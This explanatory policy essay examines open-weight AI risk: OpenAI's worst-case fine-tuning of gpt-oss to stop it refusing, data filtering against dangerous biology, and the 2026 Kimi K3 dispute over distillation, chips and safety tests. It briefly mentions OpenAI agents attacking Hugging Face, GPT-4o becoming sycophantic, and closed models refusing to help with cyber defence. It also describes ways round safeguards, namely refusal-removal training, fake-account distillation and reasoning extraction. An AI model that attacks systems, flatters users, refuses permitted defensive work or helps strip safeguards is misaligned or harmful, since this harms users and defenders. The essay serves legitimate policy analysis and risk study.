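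| Four biology tests by SecureBio | About level | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 | No overall baseline |
| Professional hacking challenges | 3 points lower | Not compared | No baseline |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared | No baseline |

The biology training helped, partly because the model stopped refusing. The hacking training made little difference. The model usually failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but making them on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

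The researchers did not give the other open-weight models the same training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This probably made gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was. The bias worked against OpenAI's conclusion, which makes the conclusion more credible.

A bigger weakness is that marginal risk depends on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which did worse on SecureBio's tests. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was still testing, and the company cited them as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the field. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same model would have had a higher marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues accept that developers should also consider total risk.

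### A threshold nobody outside could see

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked urgent.

METR (2025) made seventeen of the recommendations, and its account shows that the review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of its six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not tell METR what they were.

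The missing criteria matter because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. It fell short on the fourth, which covered errors in published lab procedures, so that one result could decide whether a model counted as High. One of the 22 recommendations was to drop this test from the thresholds because it covered real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it and added the similar test with unpublished procedures, on which o3 also fell short of the experts. Both decisions are defensible, since beginners in a laboratory struggle to notice and correct mistakes. But OpenAI wanted to release the model and also chose the tests that kept it below the High threshold, and outsiders could not check where that threshold was.

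OpenAI had to approve the text, as with METR's GPT-5 report. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and final versions of the research paper. The reference concerned the High criteria, the subject METR was least satisfied with.

SecureBio's tests are better evidence than OpenAI's own claims because an outside organisation helped run them. The trained model performed about as well as o3. That result is reassuring only if one accepts OpenAI's judgement of o3, and in July 2025 the company had already treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The same ability also carries more risk in a model that OpenAI can't monitor.

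### Keeping dangerous text out of training

OpenAI tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge by removing hazardous text from its training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that this had little effect. After they trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing requests, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which those datasets had not been cut.

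O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, got a much stronger result. Most of them worked at the UK's AI Security Institute or EleutherAI, which develops open models and so has an interest in showing that open weights can be safe. Their filter first flagged any document containing at least two terms associated with dangerous biology. A small language model could then read the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones.

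The strict filter skipped the second step and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection. The milder filter added the second step for the last phase of training, which lowered removals in that phase from 9% of documents to 5%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They tested the models with biology questions from WMDP, the weapons-knowledge benchmark that Ren and colleagues examined. Many of its multiple-choice questions were easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, against 25% for random choice, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately.

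The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder version. The researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading compared with the unfiltered model.

The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models' scores stayed low through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, have usually failed within a few hundred steps. The study's comparison safeguards also wore off when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a customer could remove them by accident. Training on those articles didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

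In absolute terms, 300 million tokens is not much. Training on them took less than a day on two high-end chips, so an attacker who had done that much could easily continue. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to create, even though they are a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge. But nobody knows how much real data an attacker would need.

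Filtering also fails when a user supplies the information the model lacks. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions the researchers had prepared when the models were also given a passage containing each answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, reduced this problem. No combination of safeguards withstood both further training and supplied text.

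O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. This argument is convincing for a single fact but less so for laboratory work, where a model might read a paper and explain why a beginner's experiment failed. Multiple-choice questions don't measure that kind of help.

The models were also small, could not hold a conversation and were weaker than popular open-weight models of the same size. The experiment therefore can't show how well filtering would work for a frontier model, which is trained on far more text and might infer missing facts from the text that remains.

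### What remains unsolved

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems, from training data to tracking models after release. Its first two authors also helped lead *Deep Ignorance*, but the review includes the unfavourable results too. It suggests that the different outcomes for gpt-oss and the EleutherAI models may come from how each team filtered its data. Nobody can check this properly, because developers often don't report how much data they removed.

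Filtering seems to work best for a whole field of technical knowledge, but it works poorly for narrower scientific topics and for behaviour such as toxic language. Hacking is especially difficult to filter because repairing a flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it. A filter that removed this knowledge would make the model worse at protecting software, so even if filtering worked completely in biology, an open-weight version of Claude Mythos Preview would not be safe.

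Casper and colleagues accept that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make misuse too difficult or expensive for most people. They also contrast gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, with GPT-4o, a closed model. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored an earlier version, which it cannot do for downloaded copies of gpt-oss.

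There is also no settled view on how dangerous a model must be before its developer should keep the weights private. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) says that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. It argues that developers who plan to publish weights should take precautions at a lower level of capability, because they give up control on release, and that the level should also depend on who might misuse the model, where people would use it and how well society could cope. OpenAI instead judged gpt-oss by the same High threshold as its closed models, though it also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models.

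The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. Z.AI's involvement is some evidence of sincerity, since lower thresholds would restrict its own releases more than those of closed developers. But the evidence is modest, because a voluntary framework places little burden on the company until one of its models exceeds a threshold.

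Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control, saying there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. But OpenAI could contain its own agents after they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, whereas a developer could do nothing about agents running on other people's copies of its model.

### More choices than release or ban

If safeguards can last, a government has options besides allowing or forbidding a release. It could let a developer publish a version without dangerous biology knowledge while vetted laboratories paid for access to the complete model. Vaccine researchers who need to work offline would be worse off, as would anyone who relied on the harmless documents that a strict filter removes from the training data.

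A government could also ask developers to release models in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. A company would first sell access through an API, watch for misuse and fix the weaknesses it found, and then publish the weights. Several months of records from real users would be much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. But those users would know the company was watching, so the records would probably miss the most careful attackers.

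A developer has to filter the data before training, so a regulator who first examines a finished model can only get filtering added by asking the company to train the model again. To avoid that expense, the rules on filtering would have to be clear before training starts. They could be published standards, which would be easier for a small company to accept than the development licences proposed in 2023.

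### Who can afford the tests

Worst-case testing is expensive, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise to do it. OpenAI gave this as its reason for asking outsiders to review the gpt-oss method instead of repeating the work. The reason is plausible, but the arrangement leaves the largest developers as the main judges of whether their own models are safe to publish.

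A law requiring such a test before every open-weight release would impose a fixed cost that would burden small rivals most, even if legislators cared only about safety. Legislators could avoid most of this burden by requiring the test only for models near the frontier, which the framework by Tse and colleagues covers, or by paying a public body to run the tests.

Filtering is much cheaper. O'Brien and colleagues ran their filter in about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost less than $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A developer with 15 trillion tokens would have about 27 times as much text to filter, which might cost around $160,000 at the same rate. These estimates exclude staff and the work of designing the filter. The developer would also need an expensive test to show that the filter had worked.

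Meta has moved back and forth between open and closed models, though it can easily afford both. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg called open source the path forward for AI and said that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced because of safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta replaced its open-weight Llama 4 with Muse Spark, as Axios reported, and kept the new model's weights private. In August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. The Hindustan Times reported that Zuckerberg was urging the US to lower barriers for open models.

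Meta may have kept Muse Spark closed for safety reasons, or because spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI and data centres gave it a stronger reason to earn money from its models directly. Running a worst-case test like OpenAI's on both Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer would help to separate these explanations. If Muse Spark proved no more dangerous than Muse Glimmer after hostile training, commercial interest would be the more likely reason.

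## The dispute over Kimi K3 and Chinese open-weight models

By 2025 many of the best open-weight models came from China, so any rule about open weights also affected trade with China. In March, two months after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI sent the White House suggestions for a national AI plan in which it called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled. It compared DeepSeek with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment the US was removing from its networks. OpenAI proposed that countries with the freest access to American chips ban Chinese models that created privacy or security risks. A spokesperson later said the company did not want to restrict people who used DeepSeek, only to set a condition for data centres abroad. Even by that account, OpenAI was asking governments to keep a free competitor out of some markets.

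In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, a year before Kimi K3, the Trump administration valued open weights because start-ups and organisations with confidential data could use them without depending on a supplier of closed models, and because American models might become the standard abroad. It left the decision to publish with the developer, but it also ordered a federal review of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

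### Moonshot's new model

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), it had 2.8 trillion parameters and could take in a million tokens at once. Arena, a company that asks people to choose between anonymous answers, had developers compare K3 with its rivals on front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). They preferred K3 to every leading American model, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and K3 cost much less.

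A preference for K3's web pages doesn't show that it was equally good at everything. Moonshot itself claimed only that K3 approached Fable's performance. A week later the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint test of K3's hacking ability, in which it performed significantly below other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). K3 clearly threatened American companies' prices, but the best public evidence on hacking gave little reason to treat the model as an emergency.

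Moonshot also didn't publish the weights until 27 July, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). During the eleven days in which officials, start-ups and technology companies took positions on the model, nobody outside Moonshot could download it.

### Distillation and banned chips

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 and of acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. According to *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, a Reuters report in The Standard, he named the GB300 chip and claimed that Moonshot had used it in Thailand, probably for training. The US bars sales of such chips to Chinese companies. Kratsios made both claims in a post on X that gave outsiders no way to check them. The Chinese embassy called them "entirely unfounded".

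The first claim concerned distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions through its API, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks that company's terms of service. Anthropic also forbids access from China, so a Chinese developer has to hide its identity to distill Anthropic's models.

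In February 2026 Anthropic had said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fake accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, few enough that each account could look like a busy customer's. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text that Meta used to train its largest Llama model of 2024. That is far too little to build a large model from scratch, but it could help a great deal with post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and solve particular kinds of problem.

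The dates also limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. The model was suspended in June, so it had been available for fewer than four weeks when Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot had probably finished most of the pre-training by then. If Kratsios was right, Fable's answers most likely went into the final stages of training, though Moonshot could have learned from older Claude models for much longer.

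Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that K3 challenged the belief that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. These statements only partly conflict with Kratsios's, because a company can design a better architecture and also train it on answers from another company's model.

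Later evidence supported the accusation in general but came from interested parties. In September Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.AI). Anthropic is the alleged victim and a competitor, and it holds the records. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT. OpenAI later reported stopping an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

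The claim about chips has better support. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, some of them from the Blackwell line, which includes the GB300. Moonshot had not said which chips it used.

Neither accusation depends on the model's weights being open. A Chinese company that used fake accounts and banned chips to build a closed model would have broken the same rules, and outsiders would have had a harder time studying the copying.

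### Sanctions, the Entity List and 179 start-ups

Officials tried to separate their complaint about Moonshot from their support for open weights. Kratsios wrote that ordinary distillation played "a vital role" in open innovation, but that he objected to covert copying on an industrial scale. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies whose conduct amounted to theft.

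Americans need a licence to export certain goods and technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI companies to the list a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Axios reported that listing them would effectively cut off American users, which may be true of a paid service but is doubtful for weights that anyone can download. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that Zhipu was already on the list, and people could still download its models.

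Reports that the administration might ban Chinese models altogether alarmed companies that had built products on them. On 22 July the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump, Kratsios and the Commerce secretary on behalf of 179 start-ups. The signatories, who included the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, asked for targeted safeguards rather than a broad ban. Suhail Doshi, whose start-up Particle belongs to the association, predicted in The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" and the rest would have to pay Anthropic.

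Doshi had an obvious reason to make the damage sound as bad as possible, and some start-ups could have switched to American open-weight models such as gpt-oss. But even a House committee that wanted tighter limits on Chinese models found in its investigation that the US lacked a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. A start-up that lost access to K3 would probably have had to use a weaker model or pay more.

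According to The Next Web, a White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation" and said that nobody had seriously discussed a blanket ban. Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List were preliminary. The Commerce Department had opened a formal investigation into how Chinese companies were getting American chips. The investigation predicted the government's later actions better than the talk of a ban did.

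### "Open Weights and American AI Leadership"

Two days after the start-ups' letter, 25 companies and groups published another, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta led the effort, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted it in his first post on X. The other original signatories included Palantir, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and the Linux Foundation, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, and the August copy on Microsoft's website lists more than 270.

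The signatories argued that open weights increase competition, keep customers from depending on one supplier and let more people find and fix a model's faults. They asked for shared datasets and evaluation tools, more computing power for researchers and start-ups, and no "premature restrictions". They acknowledged that a developer loses control of its weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Fortune (2026) pointed out that they mentioned neither China nor Moonshot.

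They did defend distillation, which surprised Willison. The letter calls it a widely used technique and asks policymakers to use targeted measures against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models." This is close to the distinction Kratsios had drawn two days earlier. Everyone in the dispute except the accused companies agreed that fraudulent access was wrong, but they disagreed about the remedy and how far a crackdown might spread. Advocates quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) feared that treating distillation as theft would lead to restrictions on independently built models.

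When Hugging Face was responding to a cyberattack, closed models refused to help, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. This supports the signatories' argument about cybersecurity. Such refusals are a real drawback of closed models' safeguards, because a defender can't wait while a company reviews its account. But an attacker can download the same open-weight model, so we can't tell from one successful defence whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights. Vetted access of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic offer might also have solved the problem, if Hugging Face had arranged it before the attack.

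OpenAI and Google were missing from the original list and signed over the following weekend. OpenAI's signature is hard to interpret. Earlier that week, Axios had described OpenAI and Anthropic as aligned in warning officials about powerful open-weight models, although an OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness". According to The Decoder, OpenAI was reportedly still lobbying against open weights after it signed. If that report is right, signing did little to restrict the company's lobbying. The letter doesn't oppose safety tests or chip controls, and a company could support it while asking for almost any rule short of a ban.

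### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, who had accused the company of regulatory capture the year before, said it was lobbying to hold back Chinese competitors that threatened its business. Shepard and Eastland of Bloomberg reported his accusation alongside Dario Amodei's 27 July response.

In the post, on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the US and use it for military superiority or repression, and it might well keep such a model secret. He also feared that criminals would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese weights would address neither danger, because the people planning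 attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He accepted that a ban would protect Anthropic from competition but said this had never been his goal.

He asked for three measures instead:

- **Chip controls.** The US should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and it should stop smuggling and other ways around the rules.
- **Action against distillation.** The government should deter copying on an industrial scale, which in his view can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones.
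- **Mandatory safety tests.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence would take years. He wanted tests to settle the question.

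His denial is more convincing than the accusation. A ban would have hurt Anthropic's cheapest competitors, yet he gave its opponents an argument they could quote. None of his three measures would stop an American company from downloading K3. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models, which is fair if "curbs" includes limits on chips and distillation, but those limits are different from a ban on using the weights. He had little to lose by the denial, though, since the White House said it wasn't seriously considering a ban.

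The measures he did support would also benefit Anthropic. AI Central, a newsletter, argues that they fit the company's commercial position, because chip controls and action against distillation protect its investment in training. Chip controls clearly raise rivals' costs, since Chinese developers have to pay more for computing power or do without it, while Anthropic pays nothing extra and faces fewer buyers for scarce chips. But someone worried about the Chinese army and someone worried about market share could both support a policy that slows China's most capable developers. Amodei had already called for tighter chip controls in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1. His position is therefore consistent, but this doesn't help distinguish the two motives, because R1 was also a commercial threat.

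Most of the other parties' positions also fit what they sell or buy:

| Party | Position in July 2026 | Stated reason | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Against a ban, for chip controls, action on distillation and tests | Authoritarian power, cyber and biological attacks | Sells closed models that K3 undercuts |
| OpenAI | Warned about powerful open weights, then signed the letter | Wider access within national rules | Sells closed models and also publishes gpt-oss |
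| Google | Signed late | American leadership and competition | Sells closed models and cloud computing, and publishes smaller open-weight models |
| Nvidia | Led the letter | American leadership and wider access | Sells chips that run any model |
| Microsoft | Led the letter | Access and customers' control | Sells cloud computing and invests in OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Meta | Led the letter | Competition and wider access | Sells advertising and publishes some of its models |
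| Palantir | Signed the letter | Customers overpay closed developers and lose control of their data | Builds software on other companies' models |
| Little Tech Association | Against a broad ban, for targeted safeguards | A ban would destroy start-ups and do little for security | Members build products on cheap models |
| DoorDash | Signed the letter | Competition and customers' control | Uses Chinese models, including Kimi, for some internal work |
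| Moonshot | Denied distillation | K3's gains came from its own architecture | Wants customers abroad |
| Trump administration | For open weights, against covert distillation | Theft of American technology | None directly, but it wants American companies to lead |

On 1 July, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that the industry's practice of charging by the token had "gone completely wrong". Palantir had a commercial interest in this complaint, as it was expanding a partnership with Nvidia to build open-weight models for American government agencies. SpaceX, another signatory, had bought the company that developed the coding tool Cursor. That company had built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi.

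### One safety test for open and closed models

Of the three measures, mandatory testing would affect American open-weight developers most directly, and several people wanted some form of it. Senator Mark Warner had called for requiring tests of the most advanced models. Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would vet models with advice from industry, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed something similar. Amodei's version would apply the same test to open and closed models, which sounds neutral.

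The effect would depend on what the test measured. Suppose a regulator scores each model's danger from 0 to 100 and forbids the release of anything above 50. A closed model scores 70 without safeguards but 30 with its filters on, so it passes. An open-weight model scores 60 with or without filters, because users can remove them, so it fails even though it is less capable than the closed model. The regulator has scored both honestly, since the open-weight model really is more dangerous in the form people would receive, but the closed developer still ends up with one fewer competitor.

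Failing the test would also hurt an open-weight developer more. Anthropic could respond to a bad result by tightening its filters, or by selling a restricted version to the public and a fuller one to vetted customers, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An open-weight developer might have to retrain the model on filtered data or give up the release. Repeated tests would make the difference larger. Anthropic had endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, while OpenAI supported a weaker version without that requirement. If a model did badly in its second test, a closed developer could change or withdraw it, but an open-weight developer could only warn people who had already downloaded it.

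Amodei's exemption would protect a start-up that trained its own small model. It is less clear whether it would protect one that fine-tuned K3, because that product would be highly capable from the first day. If every modified version needed its own test, thousands of small companies would have to pay for testing or wait for a regulator. A rule could avoid this by requiring tests only of the original release, but the testers would then have to train the model to do harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to find out what a customer might turn it into.

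A testing requirement would also be hard to apply to foreign developers. If Moonshot refused to submit a model, an American law could either forbid American companies to use it, which would amount to a ban on that model, or let them keep using it. If the law let them, American developers would have to pay for testing and Chinese ones would not. Amodei recognised that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too. Until then, a government could test foreign models itself. The British and American institutes published their results on K3 before Moonshot had released the weights. If governments did the testing, developers would not have to pay for it, but they would still face the consequences of a bad result.

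Sometimes a test would help an open-weight developer. If K3's July result had been official, Moonshot could have used it to answer people who called the model too dangerous to download, at least about hacking. By September the same rule might have stopped a release. The House committee reports that an unnamed American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model able to build complete cyber exploits by itself, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. That comparison needs independent confirmation because it came from a competitor. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, separately made the more modest claim that Zhipu's model is the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. The committee also says that someone could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

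So a nominally neutral test would burden open releases near the frontier more, and those far below it very little. Whether the extra burden is fair depends on the marginal risk. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concern about cybersecurity credible, but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers. Legislators could limit the advantage closed developers would gain by testing for specific dangerous abilities, comparing each model with those already available to download, publicly funding the tests and setting a deadline for the results. A rule with none of these features would give Anthropic and OpenAI much of the protection a ban would have given them.

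### The congressional report and the disclosure proposal

The US had not banned Chinese open-weight models by early December 2026. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) found in mid-October that no Entity List action had followed the distillation claims. Reuters reported in November that officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies. China may have influenced this restraint by warning on 27 July that it would answer any penalties with its own.

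The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China wanted to go further. On 20 November they published findings from a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models, for which they had requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. The committees compared Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. They argued that a model may be harder to remove because anyone can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

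The investigators also suspected that the low prices would not last. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. The concern is reasonable for future versions but less convincing for a model that a company has already downloaded under a permissive licence, because the developer can't raise the price of that copy.

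Their most alarming example came from South Korea, where hackers breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports that the House committee cites, the hackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use these models, but measuring the marginal risk would also require knowing whether the hackers could have succeeded with other tools.

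The committees made 12 recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, including prohibiting Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also wanted the US to build stronger open-weight models of its own. They did not recommend a general ban, so a start-up with no government customers could keep using K3.

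The administration considered a milder measure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, another Reuters report, published by The Straits Times, says the Treasury and the White House science office discussed requiring companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. The rule would apply to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. In CNA's version of the report, Airbnb told Reuters that it ran only a limited number of Chinese models, all through American service providers.

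A disclosure rule would cost companies little to obey and would leave every model available. It would work by embarrassing companies, so it would affect well-known brands more than obscure start-ups. It would also miss many cases, because a company that buys software may not know that the supplier built it on Kimi. The government has had trouble with this too. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

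### The November rule on remote access to chips

The strongest measure was a Commerce Department rule that did not mention open weights. The US had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres in other countries. The rule began to close this gap on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who supplies covered chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This limit on computing applies to groups of linked data centres as well as single ones.

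The department measures the amount of computing in units of total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it roughly 15,800 units. The rule's threshold is 12 million units, or about 750 H100s. Each chip can realistically perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 750 of them would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which the American state laws begin to apply. The rule therefore leaves a Chinese company enough overseas computing for experiments but not for training a frontier model. A developer could rent smaller amounts from many unconnected data centres, but these would help little with one large training run.

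Data centres that already provided more than the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless they are going to qualifying American companies. It repealed a Biden-era control on exporting model weights, but that control had covered only unpublished weights and the government had never enforced it.

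The rule gave Anthropic much of what Amodei had asked for in July and went against Nvidia, which sells chips to overseas data centres. Anthropic's lobbying may have contributed, but there were other causes. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that issued the rule, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it. Officials had also been investigating Chinese access to chips since the summer. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) links the rule's timing to scrutiny of Huang's ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

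The rule is neutral toward openness, which a safety test can't be. It limits Chinese developers whether or not they publish their weights, and it doesn't limit American open-weight developers. Start-ups that use K3 can keep using it, but they may lose a steady supply of better models.

### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

Meanwhile, American companies had made distillation harder without waiting for a law. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation with Claude, a technique that can help them extract the model's reasoning. It also separated its models from one another more strictly.

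By late November, these measures and the chip rule appeared to be slowing Chinese developers. A Reuters report in The Business Times, based on anonymous sources, said Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. If that source is right, Zhipu had relied on American models to some extent. Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 the same week and claimed the much smaller model matched others with two to three trillion parameters.

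Moonshot depends more on rented chips abroad. It has released a major model about every six months, and a person who knows its operations said the interval could double if the company lost all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. The delay would give Anthropic and OpenAI roughly six more months without a cheaper new competitor from Moonshot, and would give people who defend computer systems the same extra time to prepare.

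The delay may not last. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in early December that he expected the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but he thought the limits could make China's AI industry less vulnerable over time as developers moved to Chinese chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek have already been working with Huawei on systems that use its processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, said it would become clear in 2027 whether those systems could sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.
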